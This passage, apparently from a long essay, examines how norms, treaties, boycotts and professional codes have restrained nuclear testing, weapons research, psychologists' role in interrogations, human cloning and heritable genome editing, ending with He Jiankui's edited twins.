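That seems right for the overall effort, though the treaty probably limited some kinds of work. Digging shafts cost more than dropping bombs from aircraft, and nobody could safely test the largest bombs underground. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, still about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

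Some tests were kept secret after testing moved underground. In 1993 the United States admitted to 204 tests that it had never announced, most of them small. But anyone with a good seismometer could tell that both superpowers had large, active programmes.

Pauling's petition had called for a ban because tests spread radiation and because stopping them could be a first step towards disarmament. The treaty addressed the radiation but not the arms race. It may even have made the arms race easier to continue, because the public had objected most strongly to fallout, and the laboratories found they could test under the Nevada desert without releasing much of it. Parents who had feared fallout in their children's milk then had less reason to protest.

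### France and China

France and China refused to sign the treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, little more than a year after the treaty that Kennedy had hoped would isolate it. China tested in the air 23 times, the last in 1980. France tested in the air 46 times in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974.

France and China both eventually moved their tests underground without joining the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area in protest. The next year France announced that it would stop testing in the air, and the court dropped the case because it considered the announcement binding. By then France was ready to test underground in the Pacific. The norm against fallout thus influenced governments that had never accepted it as law, but only slowly and after they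 had an alternative to testing in the air.

India had joined the treaty, and its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, did not break the treaty's terms because it took place underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers had expected this. They doubted that the treaty could stop new countries from building bombs if it left them a lawful way to test.

### The 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, in every environment. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) explains that negotiators in Geneva could not reach the unanimity their rules required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

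The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It must be ratified by 44 named states with nuclear facilities, so any one of them can block it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued that other countries could cheat and that American warheads might become unreliable without tests. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

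Yet SIPRI counts only ten tests after 1996: two each by India and Pakistan in May 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so the treaty cannot have caused either to stop, although the prospect of it may have helped. The end of the Cold War had made new warheads less urgent, and Congress imposed the American moratorium over the objections of the weapons laboratories.

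### Why the tests have not resumed

One explanation is that the leading nuclear powers no longer needed test explosions. American laboratories have data from more than a thousand tests, and they check and modify warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. France said openly that the six tests it carried out in 1995 and 1996, despite protests around the world, were partly to collect data for its simulations. It then closed its test site for good.

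Simulation explains much of the restraint of the United States and Russia, which a ban also helps to keep their lead. But most of the American simulation programme came after the 1992 moratorium, so simulation better explains why the pause lasted than why it began. It also explains less about countries that have tested less. China stopped after 45 tests and India after three, though some Indian scientists doubt that India's hydrogen bomb worked properly in 1998, which is a strong technical reason to test again.

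India's case suggests that stigma matters when other countries punish those who defy it. India's 1998 tests brought sanctions, and another test would endanger the nuclear trade it has since been allowed. It would also give Pakistan and China a reason to test. China may likewise prefer that nobody tests, if the alternative is that the United States does. These are calculations of self-interest, but they depend partly on the norm. In the 1970s there was about one test a week worldwide, whereas governments now feel obliged to punish any country that tests.

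The monitoring network makes such a test hard to hide. The organisation set up to prepare for the treaty operates stations that record seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles and gases. When North Korea tested in September 2017, 41 of the 50 planned main seismic stations were contributing data. Their data placed the explosion within an area of 109 square kilometres, about a tenth of the largest area inspectors could search under the treaty.

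Seismic waves show that something exploded, but they cannot prove that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can provide that evidence, but the xenon that the monitoring network detected after North Korea's 2017 test could not be conclusively linked to it. On-site inspections could settle such doubts, but they cannot take place under the treaty until it is in force. The uncertainty mattered little in 2017 because North Korea announced the test, but it would matter a great deal if a government carried out a very small test and denied it.

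### The threat to resume

At the end of October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War to begin testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements from the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

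Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. Vladimir Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) describes the American and Russian statements as threats to resume testing.

The accusations concern explosions too small or too well muffled for the network to identify reliably. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes it to forbid any self-sustaining chain reaction, however tiny, and has questioned whether Russia and China follow the same rule. IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, says every signatory is complying. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right, and a government that believes its rivals are cheating may feel entitled to test as well.

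On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations that China has been carrying out muffled tests. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. Such visits would come closer to the on-site inspections Kennedy wanted from Khrushchev than anything the 1996 treaty now provides.

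Weapons specialists have argued against resuming tests, for much the same reason as Bethe's panel in 1958. Losey reported in *Experts* (2025) that they agreed other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The monitoring network is short of money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, no government had openly carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017, and the United States and Russia had not acted on their threats.

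## Scientists who refused and professions that forbade: physicists and psychologists

Some scientists have tried to withhold their own knowledge or labour, which signing Pauling's petition against nuclear tests did not require. Physicists tried this several times between 1939 and 1986, but they acted voluntarily and had no power over colleagues who disagreed. American psychologists used a professional code. In 2015 their association forbade its members to take part in national security interrogations, and state licensing gave the rule some force.

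### Szilard's campaign to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting to make money and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

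News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a danger he thought unlikely and Szilard by assuming it was real.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists and a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had each found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues and asked the main American physics journal to delay the Columbia papers. Joliot's team had already published its finding, but nobody had published the average number of neutrons per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

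At the end of March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but that the journals hold them back. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival American group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, which left the French as the main group that had not agreed.

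Joliot refused because he believed in open science, but he also had practical reasons to doubt the pact. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it, and Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A press release had also misled the French into thinking Americans had already announced their result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments to uranium, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

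One well-placed laboratory was enough to defeat the scheme. Secrecy is unusually fragile because it fails as soon as anyone able to make the discovery publishes it.

The second attempt at secrecy went better. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war began, but Americans kept publishing, and their government declined to censor them. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had yet to make their names. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a scientific council to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what Americans published on the subject, without government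 involvement. The editors could stop a paper whatever its author thought of secrecy, so Breit did not have to win over every physicist.

By then, the physicists had already kept their most consequential result secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard. German physicists measured graphite themselves later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

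Weart writes that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would certainly have given the Germans a reason to check their own measurement. But a working reactor is a long way from a bomb, and in 1942 the German army gave up hope of having a bomb in time for the war. Some historians also think German officials learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement and judged purer graphite too expensive. So the secret probably delayed Germany's reactor, but it is much less likely to have prevented a German bomb. The silence also had a drawback, because Soviet physicists noticed it and drew the right conclusion.

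Szilard was willing to build a weapon. He drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to start work on one, and according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he was chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory from 1942 to 1946. His secrecy was meant to determine who got the bomb first, and it did not reduce the work on it.

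### Los Alamos, Chicago and Göttingen

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned the attempt. Historians usually call him the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Four decades later, he wrote that other scientists had stayed out of curiosity, to save American lives, or because they feared for their careers.

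The laboratory tested its first bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. One physicist among thousands of staff could hardly have delayed it, and because he had promised to stay silent, his example could not spread. He turned to the medical uses of radiation and later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

In June 1945 James Franck, who had worked on gas under Haber thirty years earlier, chaired a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory. The Franck Report advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many countries. It also predicted an arms race. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Fermi, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use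 the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed terms of surrender and rejected them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back for days, and Truman probably never saw it.

The Chicago scientists had little bargaining power left by that summer. They had already done the work, and the army could drop the bomb without them.

In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery, and his government wanted them for its new army. Eighteen West German physicists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, replied with the Göttingen declaration, in which each refused in advance to help make, test or use nuclear weapons. *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the American anti-war magazine *Science for the People*, described the government's plan as an atomic bomb project and credited the protest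 with stopping it.

The Göttingen declaration deserves only limited credit for West Germany's not building nuclear weapons. The country had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make them on its territory. Adenauer planned to equip German forces to fire American warheads, which required no German physicists, and parliament approved the plan in 1958. The declaration did help start a large public protest, and it may have made a later German bomb project harder to contemplate.

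### The boycott of missile defence research

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme on lasers, interceptors, sensors and the computers to control them. In 1984 the Pentagon set up an office to bring universities and small companies into the programme.

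Two physicists at Cornell University, postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund, began the boycott in May 1985. John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois joined forces with them. An early version of the pledge, which Physics Today printed that July, was based on the idea that the programme depended on individual scientists and engineers "at all levels of research".

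*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reproduces the pledge's final text. The signers argued that no system could protect the population reliably enough, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race and endanger existing treaties. They feared that the money would blur the line between secret and open research on campus. They warned colleagues who opposed the programme but wanted its grants that taking part would lend it a university's good name and help persuade Congress to support it. They therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", though they could still take money from the navy or work on other weapons.

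Much of this was a technical and strategic judgement about one programme. Slayton's *Discursive Choices* describes how the boycotters moved between scientific and political argument, challenging military research at universities while presenting themselves in ways that suited existing institutions. An argument that a weapon will not work can persuade people who do not share the speaker's morals, but it no longer holds if the weapon improves. Andy Ruina, a Cornell engineer who accepted no Pentagon money at all, told Science for the People that plenty of weapons do work, "which is all the more reason not to work on them".

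The pledge spread quickly. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported in October 1985 that 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in Princeton's physics department had signed. By May 1986 the organisers counted 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students among the signers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, the signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. These are the organisers' own figures, but nobody seems to have disputed them.

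Physicists as a whole were less hostile to the research than the pledge suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, described in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Respondents thought the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a critic of the programme's goals, argued for extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse.

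Refusing was also easier for some people than for others. Scientists in government and industrial laboratories rarely choose who funds them, so for many the pledge would have meant resigning. Instead, about 2,100 signed a letter asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research. Professors could usually look for other grants, though they ran some risk too. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he was not keen to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

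#### The resignation of David Parnas

David Parnas, a computer scientist and longtime US Navy consultant, earned $1,000 a day on a ten-member Pentagon panel on computing for missile defence. He resigned on 28 June 1985. His *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* describes eight short essays on why the software would never be trustworthy, which he sent with his resignation letter. The programmers could not know in advance what an attack would look like, and nobody could test the whole system realistically before the first attack. That December he told a congressional committee that such software could fail catastrophically.

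Parnas had no objection to weapons work in general. He had helped rewrite the navigation and weapon software of a fighter jet, and in Parnas (1987), *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he refused to rule out working on weapons again, except nuclear ones. He had expected to lose all his military contracts after speaking out, and was surprised to keep them.

The panel carried on, and the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* appeared that December. The panel's members, who came from industry, government and universities, judged the software feasible if designers chose a less centralised system. Parnas conceded that his refusal would not stop the programme, but it still mattered, because he gave Congress and the press an expert's account of a problem that few outsiders could have identified. He could have written the essays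 without resigning, but they would probably have had far fewer readers.

#### What happened to the money and the recruits

The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* lists the amounts presidents requested and Congress appropriated. American fiscal years begin the previous October, so the 1987 budget was the first that Congress settled after the pledge had reached its full size.

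| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Share granted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |

Spending nearly tripled in five years, so the boycott did not stop the programme, though it may have slowed its growth. If Congress had granted the same share of the request in 1987 as in 1986, the programme would have received about $0.4 billion more. But Congress had cut the request by more than a fifth before the pledge existed, it was trying to reduce a large budget deficit, and the requests were rising fast.

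Funding for university research grew even faster than the rest. Robert Krinsky, writing in Science for the People, puts the programme's payments to universities at $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987, in 1982 dollars. Payments rose more than fivefold from 1985 to 1986, as thousands of academics were pledging not to accept the money.

A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the programme had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for a tenth of them. When a scientist refused to take part, the money therefore usually went to another applicant.

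The scientists who replaced those who refused may have been less able. James Ionson, who ran the universities office, had orders to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country. He also said that most signers worked in irrelevant fields, and that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That is doubtful for research that depended on breakthroughs, though it may be true of routine testing. Some signers and sympathisers had relevant skills. Harrison Barrett, an Arizona physicist with twenty years in optical computing, shifted his work to medical imaging because of military interest in his field.

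The programme's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, first dismissed the opponents as a few diehards, but a year later admitted that their campaign was "having a lot of impact". He seems to have meant its effect on opinion. Congressional aides told Science for the People that the boycott had helped critics of the programme, but they could not separate its effect from that of the laboratory scientists' letter and several damaging technical studies. The boycott most plausibly helped the programme's critics by influencing opinion, since even a politician who knew nothing about lasers could understand that most of the professors in the best physics departments would refuse the programme's money.

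The original shield was never built, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for it, but research on missile defence continued. The programme and its successors cost $181.5 billion between 1985 and 2016, and from the late 1990s Congress often granted more money than the president asked for.

### A small model of refusal

Simple economics explains why refusal by a large share of a profession can change so little. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers, not estimates for any real programme. Employers buy one kind of skilled work, and pay adjusts until the amount they want equals the amount workers offer.

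| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| *s* | Share of suppliers who refuse | 0.3 |
| *d* | Elasticity of demand: the percentage by which employers buy less when pay rises 1% | 0.5 |
| *e* | Elasticity of supply: the percentage by which willing workers offer more when pay rises 1% | 1 |

When a share *s* withdraws, employers are short of workers and pay rises. Call the rise *p*. Employers respond by buying *d* × *p* less work, while newcomers and the remaining workers offer *e* × *p* more. Together these responses have to close the gap, so *d* × *p* + *e* × *p* = *s*. It follows that:

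- rise in pay ≈ *s* / (*d* + *e*)
- fall in work ≈ *s* × *d* / (*d* + *e*)

In the example, pay rises by about 20 per cent and work falls by about 10 per cent. Replacements do two thirds of the work the refusers withdrew. These formulas are approximations for small changes. If both elasticities stay constant, the exact figures are a 27 per cent rise in pay and an 11 per cent fall in work.

The result depends heavily on who else can do the job and how badly the employer wants it done. If nobody can replace the refusers at any price, *e* is zero and work falls by the full 30 per cent. If a government will pay any price, *d* is zero and the refusal only makes the work more expensive. If the government has a fixed budget, it buys proportionately less as pay rises, so *d* is 1 and work falls by about 15 per cent.

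Missile defence research had a fixed budget, but it had a long queue of applicants at the existing rate of pay. This means *e* was very large in the model, so the predicted fall in the number of university projects is close to zero, which matches what happened.

The model's most serious fault is that it treats all workers as interchangeable. Very few people in 1940 could have measured neutron absorption in graphite as well as Fermi and Anderson, and withholding that one measurement from publication mattered more than a thousand signatures would have. The model also leaves out the time needed to train a replacement. This may take years, and the delay could decide a war or make no difference, depending on whether a rival is close behind.

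The formula also leaves out persuasion. A public refusal can make a legislature want less of the work, as the boycotters hoped, and that effect could be larger than the loss of their labour. Refusal also has a drawback that the formula omits. If the people with the most doubts leave, nobody may be left inside to object when a programme becomes more dangerous.

### The psychologists' ban

Anyone with the ability can work as a physicist, and no board can stop them. Psychologists in the United States need a state licence to practise independently, and many states use the ethics code of the American Psychological Association in their licensing rules. The association can therefore do more than appeal to its members' consciences, but it chose not to for more than a decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

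Two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, helped to run the CIA's interrogation programme, which included waterboarding. Other psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the American military prison in Cuba. Their teams drew on a course that taught American airmen to withstand torture, according to a 2007 broadcast by Democracy Now!. Psychologists also helped to justify the CIA programme legally, since the Justice Department called it lawful partly because health professionals were monitoring it, according to *Pentagon Curbs Use of Psychologists With Guantánamo Detainees* (Risen, 2015).

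The association loosened its rules in these years. Its 2002 code let psychologists follow the law or orders if they could not resolve a conflict with professional ethics. In 2005 a task force, most of whose voting members had military or intelligence ties, decided that advising interrogators was ethical. The association insisted all along that it opposed torture. The Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding APA’s Policies and Positions* discusses at least six resolutions that the association could cite as evidence. But its critics wanted psychologists out of the interrogations altogether.

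#### The psychiatrists withdraw

Psychiatrists are medical doctors and have a separate association, which in May 2006 told its members not to take part directly in interrogating detainees. Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* (2006) reports that Pentagon officials responded on 6 June by announcing that they would in future ask psychologists for advice on interrogations, and would use psychiatrists only when no psychologist was available. The assistant secretary responsible for health said that the psychologists' position was closer to the military's.

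This is an unusually pure case of displacement. One profession refused, and within weeks the employer turned to a related one with looser rules. The psychiatrists kept their members largely out of the work, but there is no sign that fewer interrogations took place. *Psychiatrists Protest Pentagon Interrogations* reports that the army did not regard the statement as an ethical guideline, so the rule was weaker than it looked even among psychiatrists.

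#### The Hoffman report and the ban

Ordinary members of the psychologists' association wanted restrictions before its leaders did. In a 2008 referendum, about 59 per cent of voters supported keeping psychologists out of prisons that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for human rights. The leaders did not make the result an enforceable part of the ethics code.

The association later hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He reported in July 2015 that some association officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethics rules from restricting military interrogations, partly to please the department, a major employer of psychologists. Four prominent psychologists named in the report published a long rebuttal, and some of the people the report criticised later sued for defamation.

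In August the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from any involvement in national security interrogations. It also barred them from treating detainees at places the United Nations had found in breach of international human rights law, including Guantánamo, unless they worked for the detainees or an independent group.

The Pentagon complied within months. In December General John Kelly, whose command oversaw Guantánamo, ordered psychologists to stop working with detainees so that they would not risk their licences. No physicists' pledge had ever led to an order like this. Senior officials asked the psychologists' association to reconsider, but it refused.

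The order had little immediate effect on interrogations. President Barack Obama had ended the harsh methods in 2009, and Risen reports that no interrogations were under way at Guantánamo, where six psychologists served at a time and staff interviewed detainees only at the detainees' request. The immediate practical effect was on medical care, because psychologists left the unit that treated detainees and psychiatrists, nurses and medical orderlies took over. In 2006 the Pentagon had made the opposite change in interrogations, replacing psychiatrists with psychologists.

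Licensing boards had also done little before 2015. The Texas board dismissed a complaint against Mitchell in 2011, and officials in New York declined to investigate an army psychologist who had advised interrogators at Guantánamo. Kelly reacted to the risk that boards would start to act on complaints under a clearer rule. An employer that needs licensed staff has to take that risk seriously, whereas Ionson could fund another physicist if one refused. Software engineers need no licence, so those who refused military work at Google in 2018 were closer to the physicists' position.

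How strict an enforceable code is depends on who writes it. The American Chemical Society lobbied for poison gas in the 1920s, and leaders of the psychologists' association used its code for years to permit what many members wanted to forbid. If the 2015 rule had existed in 2002, the CIA's lawyers could have lost part of their argument, though the agency might have replaced the psychologists with doctors or unlicensed advisers. The association has since kept to its decision, and in 2018 its council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees at Guantánamo again.

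## Human cloning and edited embryos

To clone an animal, biologists replace an egg's nucleus, which holds most of its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy, and start the egg dividing. In reproductive cloning, they place the embryo in a womb, where it may grow into a genetic copy of the original. In research cloning, which supporters call therapeutic cloning, they take the embryo apart after a few days for its stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue.

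Nearly every government that has taken a position opposes cloning people, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Scientists were almost as united against making babies with edited genes, yet a Chinese scientist did it in 2018 and several American companies now hope to do the same. Although neither technique is a weapon, both tested whether a norm could restrain researchers and doctors who could win money or fame by breaking it.

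### The reaction to Dolly

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had cloned an adult sheep to produce Dolly. On 4 March President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. A presidential commission advised in June that trying to clone a child was unacceptable for the time being, mainly because it was unsafe. In September a federation of American biology societies endorsed a voluntary five-year moratorium. The World Health Organization and UNESCO condemned reproductive cloning the same year, and in January 1998 nineteen European countries signed a protocol forbidding it.

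Biologists gave up little under the moratorium, because few of them wanted to clone a person and they could still clone animals and study human cells.

Japan made human cloning a crime in 2000, with up to ten years in prison. Britain passed a similar law in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that cloned embryos fell outside the country's existing rules. The United States never passed a federal ban, although hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies. The House of Representatives voted twice to ban research cloning as well, but the Senate would not, and neither side would settle for a ban on cloning babies alone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, which it would not give.

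The same dispute prevented a UN treaty on human cloning. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, member states had discussed a treaty since 2001, and the George W. Bush administration pushed for it to cover every kind of cloning. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, which asks governments to ban all human cloning insofar as it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life.

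United Nations (2005), the official record of the meeting, gives the vote on the declaration as 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Thirty-six members were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 member states voted for it. Many of those who voted against it wanted reproductive cloning banned but objected that the wording could also condemn research cloning. India said it was totally opposed to reproductive cloning, and Singapore's delegate said that members were still unanimous in opposing it. Norway opposed both kinds of cloning but voted no because the declaration lacked consensus. Britain and South Korea said that the declaration would not change what they did.

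The declaration is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the norm. A binding treaty against reproductive cloning alone might have passed easily, since nearly everyone would have accepted it, but supporters of a wider ban gave it up. This fits Crootof's observation that clear and narrow bans do better.

### Why there are no cloned people

The best rival explanation is that cloning works badly. The Roslin team put new nuclei into 277 eggs and got one lamb, Dolly. Cloned animals of many species die before birth or soon after it, often with abnormal organs. Monkeys were harder still, and Chinese scientists announced the first ones cloned by Dolly's method only in January 2018, more than two decades after her birth. They transferred 79 embryos made with cells from a fetus and got two healthy monkeys. They also transferred 181 made with adult cells, but only two infants were born and both soon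 died. A doctor who tried this with people would need many egg donors and surrogate mothers, and would have to expect miscarriages and dead or disabled babies.

Few people need a clone, either. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, or in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory. Cloning would offer something new mainly to people who cannot produce eggs or sperm but insist on a genetically related child, and to people who want a copy of someone who has died. Wanting to copy the dead may be more common than it sounds. Pet owners pay around $50,000 for a cloned dog, which most countries allow.

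These explanations are hard to separate from the norm. Breeders and companies worked for years to improve the cloning of cattle, horses and dogs, but nobody could openly do the same for children. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, so the first steps work in humans, but nobody has published an attempt at the remaining ones. Technical difficulty probably explains why no human clone was born in the years just after Dolly, but the norm better explains why no reputable laboratory has since tried to reduce that difficulty.

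### False claims

Several people outside respectable science said they had cloned a human. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised DNA tests, then said the parents had refused because they feared losing custody of her. It announced more cloned births but never proved any of its claims.

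Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor famous for helping a 62-year-old woman have a baby, said in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone. In 2009 he said he had produced three cloned children some years before. He gave no evidence, citing the families' privacy. Panayiotis Zavos, a former partner of Antinori's, said in 2009 that he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women and that no lasting pregnancy had resulted.

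The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk worked openly on research cloning, which his country allowed. In 2004 and 2005 he reported in *Science* that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and he became a national hero. A former member of his laboratory tipped off television journalists, and in January 2006 his university concluded that he had fabricated the results. He had used more than 2,000 eggs from about 120 women. A court later gave him a suspended sentence for embezzlement and for buying eggs. His cloning of a dog was genuine, however, and he went on to clone pets for paying customers.

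The false claims are weak evidence of a hidden cloning industry. Comparing a child's DNA with that of the person copied would show within days whether the child was a clone, and a match would have made Clonaid or Antinori world-famous. Neither ever produced such a test, which suggests that they had no clone. Hwang had a leading laboratory, public money and a huge supply of eggs, and still could not complete a much easier step than producing a cloned child.

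Failed attempts are harder to check because they leave no child to test. Zavos's account could be true, and if so, he found somewhere to work despite the bans. A family with a real clone would have good reason to keep quiet, so a secret birth can't be ruled out, but the monkey results make one unlikely.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. CRISPR, which scientists first described as an editing tool in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Doctors already treat patients this way, and the patients' children normally don't inherit the changes. But a person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on to their children. Specialists call this heritable genome editing.

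At first many Western scientists also opposed editing embryos that were not meant to be implanted. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team in China edited embryos that could not have developed into babies. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) recount in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the team's paper, and that Western scientists had generally abandoned such work. Within five years other groups had published more than ten similar papers, and in many countries the controversy had faded. The norm against edited babies kept its formal support even as the norm against laboratory editing gave way.

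That support was conditional. Most of the position papers reviewed in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* opposed heritable editing "at the current time". In 2017 a committee of the American national academies went further, saying heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases. An ambitious scientist could read such wording as a list of requirements to meet.

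In November 2018, just before an international meeting on genome editing in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had produced twin girls from edited embryos. Because the twins' father carried HIV, He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells. The procedure had almost no medical purpose, since clinics could already wash sperm to keep fathers from passing on the virus. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV. A third edited baby was born the next year.

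A Chinese ethical guideline from 2003 forbade this. The project also had a hospital ethics approval, which Chinese investigators later called a forgery.

#### Who knew

He Jiankui's project was secret, but he had told several scientists in the United States about it. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that the work put the child's health at risk and that he would rather not be kept informed, but he remained an adviser until the news broke. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University had heard the plan months earlier and criticised it to He Jiankui in person. Stephen Quake, also at Stanford, knew of the plan and the pregnancy. He had urged He Jiankui to obtain ethics approval, and Stanford later cleared Quake of misconduct. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate,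 told reporters that he had been present when couples gave their consent. His lawyers later said that he had done no human research on the project.

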